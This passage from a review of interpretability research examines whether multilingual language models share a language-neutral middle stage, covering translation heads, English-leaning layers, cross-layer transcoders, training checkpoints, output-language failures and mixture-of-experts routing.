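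However, a product of scores would miss other ways a combination might matter, such as an advantage for translating between close relatives like Spanish and Portuguese. A broader analysis gave each language one number for how well the model translates from it and another for how well the model translates into it. Adding the source language's first number to the target language's second explained 93 per cent of the variation for Llama and 88 per cent for Aya, so little of the variation can be due to anything specific to a pair.

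The link to skill in a single language is less consistent. Scores on a grammar test explained only 29 per cent of the variation for Llama and 24 per cent for Aya. The models' success at predicting text in each language explained almost none, perhaps because predictions per token are hard to compare when languages are split into different numbers of tokens. The knowledge test may explain so much of the variation because its scores reflect how much training data a language had, which would affect translation too.

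For causal evidence, the researchers turned to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They kept a correct translation r fixed and gave the model either the sentence it translates or an unrelated one:

M = log P(r | right sentence) − log P(r | wrong sentence).

They then estimated how much of M depended on each head, for all 56 directions between eight languages. In Llama, the most important heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32. Nine of the top ten ranked among the 30 most influential heads in every direction, and the other did so in all but one. Since 42 of the directions do not involve English, the model evidently uses much the same heads for German to Turkish as for English to Turkish.

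Replacing the output of ten such heads with its average lowered translation scores about twice as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. It also reduced the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the knowledge test more than replacing random heads did. On the grammar test, the damage was about the same as for random heads, and Brinton and colleagues accept that the heads are not completely independent of the task. The heads also mattered much less for copying than for translating. The top head in Llama had an average effect of 1.08 when the model translated a sentence, but 0.14 when it repeated one in the same language. Copying may bypass the shared space, or the heads may be more specialised in translation than the hypothesis suggests.

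The last test concerned training. If translation goes through a shared space, a model that is weak in Xhosa, a South African language, should translate it better after simply reading more Xhosa. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 million tokens. One version saw ordinary text, 80 per cent of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. The other saw Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations. For Llama, the score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81 with ordinary text and to 24.88 with pairs, so ordinary text achieved

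(24.81 − 16.84) ÷ (24.88 − 16.84) = 99 per cent

of the gain. For TinyAya, a model with 3 billion parameters, the figure was 73 per cent.

Both models still scored very low when translating into Xhosa. From English, Llama's score rose from 1.39 to 2.49 with ordinary text and to 4.25 with pairs, so ordinary text produced 38 per cent of the gain that pairs did. TinyAya scored slightly higher with ordinary text (4.00) than with pairs (3.79). Reading more Xhosa helped the models understand it, but neither kind of training taught them to write it well. The result is therefore good evidence about getting Xhosa into the shared space, but much weaker evidence about turning what is in that space back into Xhosa.

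Brinton and colleagues expect models to use translation-specific mechanisms as well as a common space, and they note that pretraining may need translated text for a common space to form. They studied only three fairly small models, looked at the heads' effects only at the last token of the prompt, and relied on BLEU, which may exaggerate the importance of the target language because its scores depend on exact wording.

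Despite its name, the hypothesis is compatible with an English pivot. A model that translated German into English and then English into Turkish would also depend on its skill in each language separately, reuse the same heads and benefit from training on more Xhosa. The study is evidence against a separate mechanism for every language pair.

### Larger models and the language of the prompt

All this might suggest that better models share more. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found something close to the opposite. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the language of the question with that of their English translations:

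lean = log [P(options in the question's language) ÷ P(options in English)].

In the smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, the middle layers leaned towards English. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's own language was ahead from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models also gave it more weight. Plots of the hidden states for 50 questions, which don't rely on the output head, showed a similar difference. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, most languages lay together between layers 18 and 38. In the largest Gemma, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into tighter clusters.

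A stronger lean towards the question's language often went with lower consistency, meaning that the model ranked the answers less similarly across languages. On a translated knowledge test in 15 languages, the correlation between the lean and consistency was −0.9 in Gemma 2 2B. In the largest Gemma it was −0.4, which was not statistically significant. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have the capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. But the correlation does not always weaken with size. On a test of commonsense, it stayed at about −0.9 in all three Qwen models.

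Part of the correlation may come from tokenization. The researchers averaged over the tokens of each answer, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess once the model has seen the earlier ones. Languages whose words break into many pieces could therefore appear to have a high probability in the lens, and models often do badly in those languages. This affects the comparison between model sizes less, because models in the same family split words the same way.

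To test whether the connection is causal, Lim and colleagues computed a steering vector for each language from the model's states at the end of 50 questions and their English versions. Adding the vector moves the model towards English, and subtracting it moves the model away. Adding it at two to three times its normal strength made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and its answers more consistent with those it gave in English, while subtracting it made the model worse. Larger models benefited less. On two of the three tests, steering Qwen 2.5 32B towards English could make its answers more consistent but less accurate.

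The vector contains every difference between an English question and its translation, including any difference in how well the model understands them. Steering may therefore help because it makes the model's state more like its state for a question it can answer. The researchers did not try steering towards another strong language, such as Spanish, which might have worked just as well. The model also only had to choose a letter in these tests, so the results don't show whether steering would help it write an answer in Swahili.

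These findings seem to conflict with those from Claude, where the larger model shared more features between languages, but the two studies measure different things. Feature overlap counts the features active on both texts, while the lens shows which words a state is nearest to. A larger model could share more features and still add a stronger signal for the language of the prompt, which would move its states nearer to that language's words. But Lindsey and colleagues compared only two models, so the difference between them might also come from how Anthropic trained them.

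### Which version each result favours

| Result | Version favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts averaged over languages (Dumas and colleagues) | None in particular | A shared space would survive averaging whether or not it is English |
| Circuits for "small" (Lindsey and colleagues) | English-leaning | The concepts are shared, but their links to English words are stronger |
| Steering of sentiment (Wu and colleagues) | Neutral or translation | Both predict that vectors from different languages work equally well |
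| Steering of topics (Schut and colleagues) | English-leaning | English vectors work best, unless they are merely cleaner |
| Translation (Brinton and colleagues) | None in particular | The tests count against separate mechanisms for each pair, not against a pivot |
| Smaller Gemma and Qwen models (Lim and colleagues) | English-leaning | The middle layers lean towards English, and steering towards it helps |
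| Larger Gemma and Qwen models (Lim and colleagues) | None of the three | The states move towards the language of the question |

The translation version has the least support. Only one result fits it, and that result fits the neutral version equally well. Claude's circuits also go from the shared concept of largeness to the French or Chinese word without needing the English word in between. The English-leaning version has the most support, but in Claude much of the lean toward English is in the links to output words, so it could belong to the output stage as much as to the middle one. The larger Gemma and Qwen models are a problem for all three versions, since each assumes that languages come together in the middle layers and stay together until the output stage.

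## How training shapes the stages

Many of the models that lean towards English learned mostly from English text, so their shared middle stage might exist only because one language dominated the training data. Alternatively, any network that has to learn several languages might form such a stage, and the training data would determine only which language lies nearest to it. Training a model without English is a direct way to test these explanations.

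### A shared middle without English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes a staged workflow model. The researchers trained five networks, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Four learned from English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text and the other languages sharing the rest equally. The fifth learned from equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

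They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each network. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which imitates one feed-forward block, it imitates all of them together. A feature that reads the hidden state at layer j can add to the output of the block in that layer and in every later one:

z(j) = ReLU(E(j) h(j) + b(j))

output(k) ≈ c(k) + sum of D(j, k) z(j) over all layers j up to k.

Here h(j) is the state that enters the block in layer j, and z(j) lists how active each feature is. E and D are learned weight matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A single feature can therefore represent a concept that persists across several layers, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a series of nearly identical features.

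For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of the languages that activate it, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds equally to French and English only scores 0.43. In all four mixtures with English, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English produced the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6.

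Not all features in the middle layers were shared across languages. When the model predicted a function word, such as "of" after "It was a piece", it relied mainly on features specific to one language. Near the end of the network, a few features were active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in their own language. Replacing one language's features with another's moved the prediction towards the second language, though getting the exact word usually took further changes.

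The researchers' description of the shared middle as an architectural property is a little too strong, because four smaller models with only four layers each had similar scores at every depth. Those models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference. The low scores in the first layers are also less informative, because many features there respond to a single token, and a token like "flower" occurs mostly in one language regardless of how the network processes it.

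Still, the result removes the simplest objection to a language-neutral middle stage, that it only looks neutral and actually works in English, but it does not show that the middle stays neutral when one language dominates. A feature that is active in all five languages scores 1 even if its strongest links lead to English words, as they did in Claude.

The researchers tried to measure how strongly English pulls other languages towards it by counting how many of the features specific to another language were also specific to English. They report that this overlap rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English in the training data rose from 20 to 90 per cent. But they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. Apart from exact ties, no feature can meet that condition for two languages, so the overlap should be close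 to zero. There must be an error in the definition or the calculation, which makes these percentages poor evidence of a pull towards English.

Chinese Llama is better evidence that training data can change which language the middle layers favour. Its developers took an English-centred Llama model, added Chinese tokens to its vocabulary, and trained it further on Chinese text and instructions. When Zhao and colleagues decoded its middle layers, they found mostly Chinese tokens, whatever the language of the question. The new vocabulary may partly explain this, as it may for Swallow, which had similar further training in Japanese. But Zhong and colleagues still found some English in Swallow's layers. The Chinese instructions may explain the difference between the two models, but the teams also used different methods to read the layers.

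### Why some languages still do worse

In the transcoder study, equal amounts of training data did not make a model equally good at all languages, as might be surprising if languages share their middle layers. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90 per cent English tended to repeat "men". It lacked a group of features for men and women that was active in most of the other languages. When the researchers added that group and weakened the features for copying, the model gave the right answer.

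The model trained on equal amounts of all five languages had a similar problem with the prompt "Football, cycling, baseball are all", which it completed incorrectly only in Arabic. Strengthening its features for sports corrected the answer, after the researchers searched a wide range of strengths for ones that worked. The repairs show that these features can produce the right answer, but not that their weakness was the only problem.

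Tokenization causes part of the trouble. The researchers built their tokenizer from equal amounts of text in each language, yet Arabic words still averaged 1.97 tokens, against 1.53 for English. By their count, 89 per cent of the Arabic tokens were meaningless fragments, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. The tokenizer split the Arabic for "the radar", for instance, into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first few layers had to reassemble such words before they could do much with the meaning, and a weaker signal reached the shared features.

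The researchers also fine-tuned the model on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the altered features became stronger. They conclude that weak late features limit the model's performance in these languages. This is plausible, but changing the last layers is also an easy way to improve next-word prediction, so fine-tuning may alter them even when the original problem is in earlier layers.

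### Copying comes before translation

A finished model doesn't show which stage formed first, so in *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and saved it 200 times during training. Half of its 37 billion training tokens were English, and the rest came equally from eight other languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian. The researchers added no translated text, although the data contained some by accident. At each checkpoint, they gave the model five examples of translated words and asked it to translate a sixth, using 100 words in 72 language pairs.

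| Training tokens | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | A third of its answers merely repeated one of the five examples, the highest share at any point |
| 7.5 billion | Repeating the word it should have translated became the commoner kind of copying |
| 9.5 billion | It could copy a word on request 94% of the time, and scored above 90% on grammar tests in six European languages |
| 11 billion | It first translated words that share no tokens with their translations |
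| 37 billion | It translated 32% of the words correctly |

Copying is often a sensible guess. For example, "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. But copying can also cause an error partway through a word. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (German for "mistaken"), the model copied "irr" and then completed it as "irréparable".

Much of this copying depends on the first three layers. Halving some of their attention weights in the final model reduced exact copies from 2,203 to 964 out of 7,200 answers. Translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, mainly on words for which copying was correct. The early layers therefore both convert words into shared concepts and influence whether the model uses those concepts or just repeats the input.

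### When each block of layers matures

The researchers then built hybrid models by combining layers from different points in training, a technique others use to combine separately fine-tuned models. They divided the 24 layers into a bottom block (0–9), a middle block (10–15) and a top block (16–23). To test the middle block, they replaced it in the finished model with the same layers from an earlier checkpoint, without further training.

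Middle layers taken from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, were enough to reach 90 per cent of the finished model's accuracy. Those from 25 billion tokens were enough to reach 98 per cent. The middle layers were therefore nearly ready well before the model's own translations were that accurate.

The bottom block seems to have been mostly what held the model back. Every hybrid with the finished bottom layers translated better than the unaltered checkpoint, while inserting only the finished middle layers brought no improvement. The middle layers may have failed to help partly because they are adapted to the kind of input that finished bottom layers provide. The researchers conclude that the bottom and middle blocks develop at the same time.

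The researchers also found the stages less distinct than the staged model suggests. In the logit lens, words for the same concept had similar scores in all nine languages until about layer 15, when the word in the correct language began to score higher. The researchers suspect that translating a word involves little more than moving into and out of the shared space, and that mathematics might show a clearer middle stage. Skipping the entire middle block would have shown how much translation needs it. The choice of stage boundaries also matters, and the researchers accept that no single division is correct for every task.

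That whole run was less than 1 per cent as long as the training of EuroLLM 1.7B, a European model trained on 4 trillion tokens. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues applied the concept-patching method of Dumas and colleagues to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM. If the model had first learned separate concepts for each language and merged them later, states from English prompts should at first have worked much better than states averaged over other languages. English had a small early lead, but only when the answer was also in English. For answers in Chinese and Russian, the averaged states generally worked as well as the English ones or better. A shared space therefore already existed at the earliest checkpoints.

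The model could use that space better in languages that made up a larger share of the data. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. Translation in less common languages improved during the last tenth of training, when EuroLLM's developers switched from text translated mostly to and from English to text translated among many languages. But they also raised the share of books, Wikipedia and other high-quality text from 9 to 34 per cent, so the new translations may not account for all of the improvement.

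The study also qualifies an earlier finding that averaging over languages makes the concept clearer. Some of the improvement came from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM's answer changed from "avocado" to "attorney" after patching. The other languages in the average have different words for the two, which removed the ambiguity.

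### What newer models share

In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models, from the first Llama to Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, to look for changes between generations. Three of them, Yiran Zhao, Kenji Kawaguchi and Wenxuan Zhang, had also worked on MWork, and the team used the same method, PLND, to find neurons.

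They ran it on English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. A neuron was "shared" if PLND selected it for all six languages, and "exclusive" to a language if PLND selected it for that language but not for all six. The second label is misleading, because a neuron that served English, French and German would count as exclusive to each of them. The shared neuron ratio is

(number of shared neurons) ÷ (average number of exclusive neurons per language).

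Within a family of models, the ratio and scores on multilingual tests both rose from one generation to the next. Their average correlation was 0.92, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models has only three members.

Chen and colleagues then deactivated each kind of neuron and measured the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token. For each language,

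importance = (rise per shared neuron) ÷ (rise per exclusive neuron).

In the first Llama and Qwen 1.5, neurons shared across languages and neurons specific to one language mattered about equally. In Qwen 2.5, losing the shared neurons did far more damage than losing the language-specific ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons have become language-agnostic and support abstract thought.

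Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it grows exponentially with loss. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and deactivating exclusive neurons raises it to 5, while deactivating the same number of shared neurons raises it to 10. The loss rises 2.7 times as much in the second case, but perplexity rises 156 times as much. The test also used ordinary web text, so the shared neurons might do something that all text requires and that is unrelated to reasoning.

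This conclusion differs considerably from MWork. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues argued that neurons shared by all languages were only a subset of the language-specific ones, since deactivating them as well barely affected Mistral's arithmetic. The newer paper describes shared neurons as the core of recent models and replaces reasoning in English with language-independent thought. Both findings could be right if models came to share more neurons across languages in the meantime. But the new evidence does not rule out an English pivot. If a model converted every question into English, the neurons that process English would be active for all six languages and count as shared. The neuron counts also cover the whole network, so they don't show whether the change happened in the middle layers.

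Chen and colleagues predicted from their account that a model should gain more from training its exclusive neurons once its shared neurons are mature. Llama 3.1 8B had the most important shared neurons of the three models they trained, and training its exclusive neurons raised its average MGSM score by 4.0 points. Llama 3.2 3B, whose shared neurons were less important, gained 5.7 points from training shared neurons and 3.6 from training exclusive ones. Llama 3.2 1B had the least important shared neurons, but it also gained more from training exclusive neurons (4.2 points) than shared ones (3.1). Three models are too few to establish the pattern.

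Training a model on more languages does not necessarily make those languages share more neurons. BLOOMZ officially covers 46 languages, but in the appendix to their MWork paper, Zhao and colleagues report that its languages shared markedly fewer neurons than those of Mistral or Vicuna. Their main text, however, says BLOOMZ follows similar patterns to the other two. BLOOMZ's middle layers still decoded mostly into English, so English in the readout does not imply that languages use the same neurons. Chen and colleagues link sharing to how well a model handles its languages rather than how many it covers, but their 20 models did not include BLOOMZ, which would have been a useful test of that distinction.

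## How the output stage produces one language

A model's languages may share much of their processing in the middle layers, but the reply has to be in one language. For example, to continue the French sentence "J'ai vu la" ("I saw the") with the concept of a green car, a model must select French, produce the word "voiture", put it before the adjective, and use the adjective's feminine form, "verte". The Type-2 transfer neurons of Llama 3 and the late language-specific features found with transcoders both suggest that much of this work happens near the end of the network, but they don't show whether it happens in one step or several.

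### Wrong answers and wrong languages

If the right answer to a Spanish question is "Londres", answering "París" is a task failure because the city is wrong, while answering "London" is a language failure because the city is right but the word is English. *LinguaMap* (2026) draws much the same distinction, between a model that writes in the correct language but fails a task it can do in English, and one that solves the task but answers in another language. A simple accuracy score counts both as errors, although only a language failure points clearly to the output stage, so researchers also measure language fidelity, the share of outputs in the intended language.

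A model can fail to keep to the right language in most of its replies. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave Llama 3 8B requests in 15 languages. On average, only 36.5 per cent of its replies were entirely in the right language, and in Hindi only 8 per cent were. Most of the stray text was English. When the researchers replaced just the first stray token in each reply with the one that a multilingually tuned copy of the model would have written, the average rose to 68.9 per cent. Much of the problem therefore comes from a single token, after which the model continues in that token's language.

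Using the tuned lens, Nie and colleagues found mostly English tokens in the early and middle layers, whether or not the reply later went wrong. In the last few layers, tokens of the intended language overtook the English ones in good replies but not in bad ones.

The researchers also looked for feed-forward neurons that made the stray token more likely and that mattered less in the multilingual copy. Setting 100 of these to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7 to 77.8 per cent across 14 languages, and from 16.5 to 82.7 per cent in Hindi. Scores on two tests of understanding hardly changed. Zeroing neurons cannot add knowledge of Hindi, so Llama 3 must already have had a Hindi continuation available but given English a higher probability. The important neurons were concentrated in the final layers, but the method favours late neurons because it measures only a neuron's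 immediate effect on the next token.

### The translation barrier

A model can also find the right concept and write in the right language but choose the wrong word. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) group this error with writing in the wrong language, because in both cases the model has solved the task but failed to express the result. They hypothesize that such failures account for a large share of the poor output in languages with little training data.

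They tested it by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B to translate single words. They chose 400 English words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect equivalents and synonyms in 35 other languages. The models translated the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of the 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. The instructions were always in English. Llama officially supports 8 of the 36 languages, and Aya supports 24.

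To find out whether a model had the right concept before its last layer, the researchers decoded the earlier layers with the logit lens. For words of several tokens, they fed the final layer's choice back in after each token. An intermediate answer counted as correct if it matched a listed equivalent in any language except the source. On the way from the Spanish "lento" ("slow") to the Uzbek "sekin", for example, the lens showed "chậm", the Vietnamese word for "slow", near the end of the network. For each word,

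loss = (1 if any layer before the last is correct, otherwise 0) − (1 if the last layer is correct in the target language, otherwise 0).

Suppose the model has to translate the Spanish "gata" ("female cat") into Marathi, an Indian language that neither model officially supports. If an intermediate layer gives the English "cat", the first term is 1. If the last layer then gives anything other than an accepted Marathi word, the second term is 0 and the loss is 1. If no layer had found a word for "cat" in any language, the loss would be 0, and the error would count as a task failure. Adding up the losses gives

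translation share = total loss ÷ number of wrong final answers.

| Source language | Translation share, Llama 3.1 8B | Translation share, Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Hindi | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Telugu | 52.1% | 17.5% |

The shares are averages over the target languages. Failed conversion accounted for more than half of the errors in 78 per cent of language pairs for Llama and 65 per cent for Aya. The highest share for any pair was 91.1 per cent, when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. Aya's figure for Telugu is low because it identified the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words, so most of its errors arose before the conversion stage.

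A larger model seems to improve mainly at the conversion. On four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B found the right concept about as often as the 8B version but gave more correct final answers. Its translation share was lower but still high.

The target language was rare among the correct answers in the lens output until about the last four layers, where its share rose sharply. In about 92 per cent of cases where the final answer was correct, the lens had shown a correct word in another language at an earlier layer. English made up 48.5 per cent of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7 per cent in Aya, and most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training data. A strict English pivot would not produce this mixture, especially after English instructions.

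For this count of languages, Bafna and colleagues treated every layer up to the fourth from last as task-solving. They describe this cut-off as heuristic, because the switch is gradual and its exact position varies between language pairs. The cut-off doesn't affect the translation share, which uses any layer before the last. It also isn't evidence that the output stage begins four layers from the end, since the logit lens can miss an earlier choice of language.

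The scoring also favours the hypothesis. It accepts a correct intermediate answer at any of several layers and in any of 35 languages, but checks the final answer only once, in one language. The word lists are also uneven, accepting an average of 12.9 words per concept in Russian but only 2.3 in Marathi, 1.4 in Catalan and 1 in Amharic. A good Catalan synonym that is missing from the list would count as a failed conversion. This may help explain why Aya's highest translation share, 82.3 per cent, was between Spanish and Catalan, which are closely related. Some of the failures must be real, though, because the larger Llama did better with the same lists.

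The search for the concept depended partly on the target language. Starting from Spanish, Aya found the right concept 32.9 percentage points less often when the target was Amharic than when it was English. Better conversion into the target language would therefore not be enough to close the gap between languages.

### From words to facts

The biggest limitation is the task, word translation. Once a model has mapped "gata" to a concept, little remains except producing a word for it in another language, so there is hardly any middle stage where it could fail. Bafna and colleagues limit their claims to word translation and point out that for summaries or open-ended answers, even defining a correct intermediate concept would be hard.

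Factual questions are a harder test, though the answers are still one word. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the intermediate layers, but the model answered "多伦多" (Toronto), so the last layers changed the city as well as the language.

Over many such questions, the correct answer in English began to fall in the model's ranking at layer 28 of 32, while the correct answer in the question's language kept rising. This agrees well with the rise over the last four layers in word translation. Wang and colleagues also bypassed the computations of the final layers with a linear shortcut, which made answers more accurate and more consistent across languages, so the final layers were evidently replacing some correct answers with wrong ones.

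How often this happens depends on the task. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. The correct English answer had reached the top of the ranking in the intermediate layers in only 21.7 per cent of the errors, so most of the errors looked like failures of recall. The comparison with word translation isn't exact, because Lu and colleagues looked only for English answers and would have missed a correct one in French or Chinese. Even so, the output stage probably causes a smaller share of the errors when a question requires more than finding an equivalent word.

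### Separating word order from language

Choosing the right word is not enough if it goes in the wrong place. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses activation patching to find out when a model settles the order of words. In one example, the main prompt asks for a French translation of "I saw the green car" and has already begun it with "J'ai vu la". A second prompt asks for a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" and begins with "Ik zag de". French puts the noun first here, while Dutch puts the adjective first. The researchers copied the activations of one layer at a time from the Dutch run into the French run, and recorded the most likely next word in Llama 3 8B:

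| Layer copied | Next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | "verte" (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | "groene" (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

Between layers 14 and 16, the model began a French phrase in Dutch order. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, Aya Expanse 8B and the smaller mGPT, and also tested the position of objects and of verbs such as "must". In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, the effect on word order alone peaked at an earlier layer than the effect on order and language together, and the concept came last. The exception was Llama 3 with objects, where word order and language changed at the same layer.

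The early effect is small. Copying a layer raised the average probability of a word that differed only in order by at most 10 percentage points, compared with up to 52 for a word that differed in both order and language. In mGPT the increase was between 0 and 2 points, so its three results are weak evidence of whether order or language came first. With verbs like "must", Llama 3 and Aya Expanse could be pushed towards one order but not the other. In a check on 27 natural sentences, Llama 3 did not show the sequence.

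Word order can therefore change at least slightly while the language stays the same. The averages do not cover the opposite case, Dutch words in French order, so they show independence in only one direction.

Llama 3 and Aya Expanse each have one attention head with an unusually strong effect on word order. Researchers replaced this head's output during translation into French with its average output for another target language. The German average generally shifted the prediction towards an adjective, as German puts adjectives before nouns. The Vietnamese average changed little, as Vietnamese puts the noun first, like French. Neither average made German or Vietnamese words noticeably more likely. In mGPT, the most sensitive head also affected the choice of language.

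In these experiments, "word order" means only which of two concepts comes next. A model could determine that without having worked out any grammar, much as a speaker might decide to mention the car before its colour. The study does not cover grammatical case or agreement between distant words, and it does not show when a model selects the feminine ending of "verte".

### More than translating back

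The word-order results are hard to reconcile with the translation version of the staged account, in which the output stage translates an English answer into the language of the reply. When Llama 3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the English word in its intermediate layers was "apple" rather than "red", because the French phrase begins with "pomme". When it translated from French into German, "red" came first. In both cases the model was preparing the next word of the reply rather than converting a finished English phrase.

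The conversion also differs from ordinary translation. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B directly translate the answers to their factual questions. The same layers contributed most in both tasks, but their feed-forward activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the tasks. The researchers then took the average difference between the hidden states in the two tasks and added it at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. When the model had found the English answer, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent. So the model had a more reliable way to produce the right word than the one it normally used.

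A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, has nothing to translate when it names what is in an image. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL 8B pictures of coloured shapes and asked about them in English, German, French or Chinese. They replaced the outputs of 32 attention heads that read the image with those from a run that used another picture and another language. The model then named the shape from the other picture in 82 per cent of cases, and always answered in the original language. Replacing the outputs of 16 other heads, in layers 19 to 35 of 36, changed the language in 95.3 per cent of cases and never made the model name the other shape. Late feed-forward blocks combined concept and language into a word. Gandikota and colleagues call this last step translation, but it has two separate inputs, neither of which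 is a sentence.

If a model handles the output language separately from the meaning, it could choose the language early and express it late. The patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues suggested such a gap in Llama 2. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where a simple classifier can identify the language with over 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14, but most language-specific neurons are in layers 24 to 28. However, the classifier may be recognising the language of the text so far rather than the language the model is about to use. If the model does choose the language early, the rise that Bafna and colleagues found in the last four layers marks the point where that choice shows up in the words the model predicts.

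Qian and Scherrer found a different order in Gemma 3 4B and their other two models, with English first, content next and most other languages only later. In Qwen 3.5 9B, these came at layers 18, 19 and 28 of 32. Related languages were hardest to separate even then. At best, a patch turned Norwegian into Swedish in 12 per cent of cases and Ukrainian into Russian, or the reverse, in 8 per cent.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Separating Syntax from Language* records the probability of one word, whereas Qian and Scherrer checked the language of whole translations. Their patch changed only the last token of the prompt. The rest of the prompt still named the original language and contained five examples of it, and the model could attend to these when generating every later word. A hidden state might therefore be enough to make the model begin a sentence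 in Swedish but not to make it continue in Swedish.

If the output stage did translate from English, its prose might read like a translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that model output does read this way, more so in other languages than in English. But models are also trained on translated text, which could have the same effect, and the study does not separate the two possible causes.

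An early choice of language can also change in the final layers. The neurons that Nie and colleagues switched off had been shifting Llama 3's replies to Hindi or Arabic prompts towards English at that stage. Tuning only the final layers might correct this shift, but it could not supply a fact that the middle layers had not retrieved.

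## Language and task in mixture-of-experts routing

A dense model runs every token through all of its neurons, so researchers have to work out which ones matter for a language. A mixture-of-experts model makes part of this easier because each of its layers has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Researchers can record which experts the model uses for Swahili and which for English.

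### How a router picks experts

A small matrix R, the router, has one row for each expert and multiplies the token's hidden state:

g = R h.

For each token, the router scores every expert in the layer. The layer runs the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that appears most in this research, has 48 layers of 128 experts each. Each layer runs eight experts per token, so the model uses only 3.3 billion of its 31 billion parameters for each token.

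Analyzing routing avoids the output head's possible bias towards English, because the router's rows correspond to experts rather than words. The router is also part of the model, so its outputs affect what the model computes next, unlike those of a probe that researchers add.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts based on a token's hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. Tokens with quite different states can also go to the same experts. Shared routing is therefore not independent evidence that hidden states converge across languages, and it may make two languages look closer than they are.

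### Routing at different depths

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four open models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. Translations rarely match token for token, so they averaged the router's probabilities over each passage. This produced a distribution q over the experts in each layer, and they compared the distributions for a passage and its translation:

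divergence = JS(q_English, q_other) ÷ (log E − average entropy of the two).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different, and E is the number of experts. The divisor is included because routers concentrate their weight on fewer experts in later layers, and more concentrated distributions can differ more. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router splits its weight equally between experts 1 and 2 for an English passage. The divergence is 0 if the weight for the Swahili version is split equally between the same two experts, 0.5 if it is split equally between experts 1 and 3, and 1 if it is split equally between experts 3 and 4.

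In Qwen3, the divergence was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end for every language. The other models fit this U-shape less well. In OLMoE, a small English-only model, most languages did not follow it, although French and Chinese did. Phi-3.5-MoE sent text in every language to the same few experts in its first layer, and the researchers could not explain why. The curves looked much the same, if slightly flatter, when the researchers measured divergence from Chinese or French, but this doesn't rule out an English pivot.

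The models tended to score higher on Belebele, a reading test that uses the same passages, in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B's. Routing for Bambara, a West African language in which the models did little better than chance, was far from that of English at every depth. The amount of training data could explain both the routing and the scores, so the correlation is weak evidence that shared routing makes a model better at a language.

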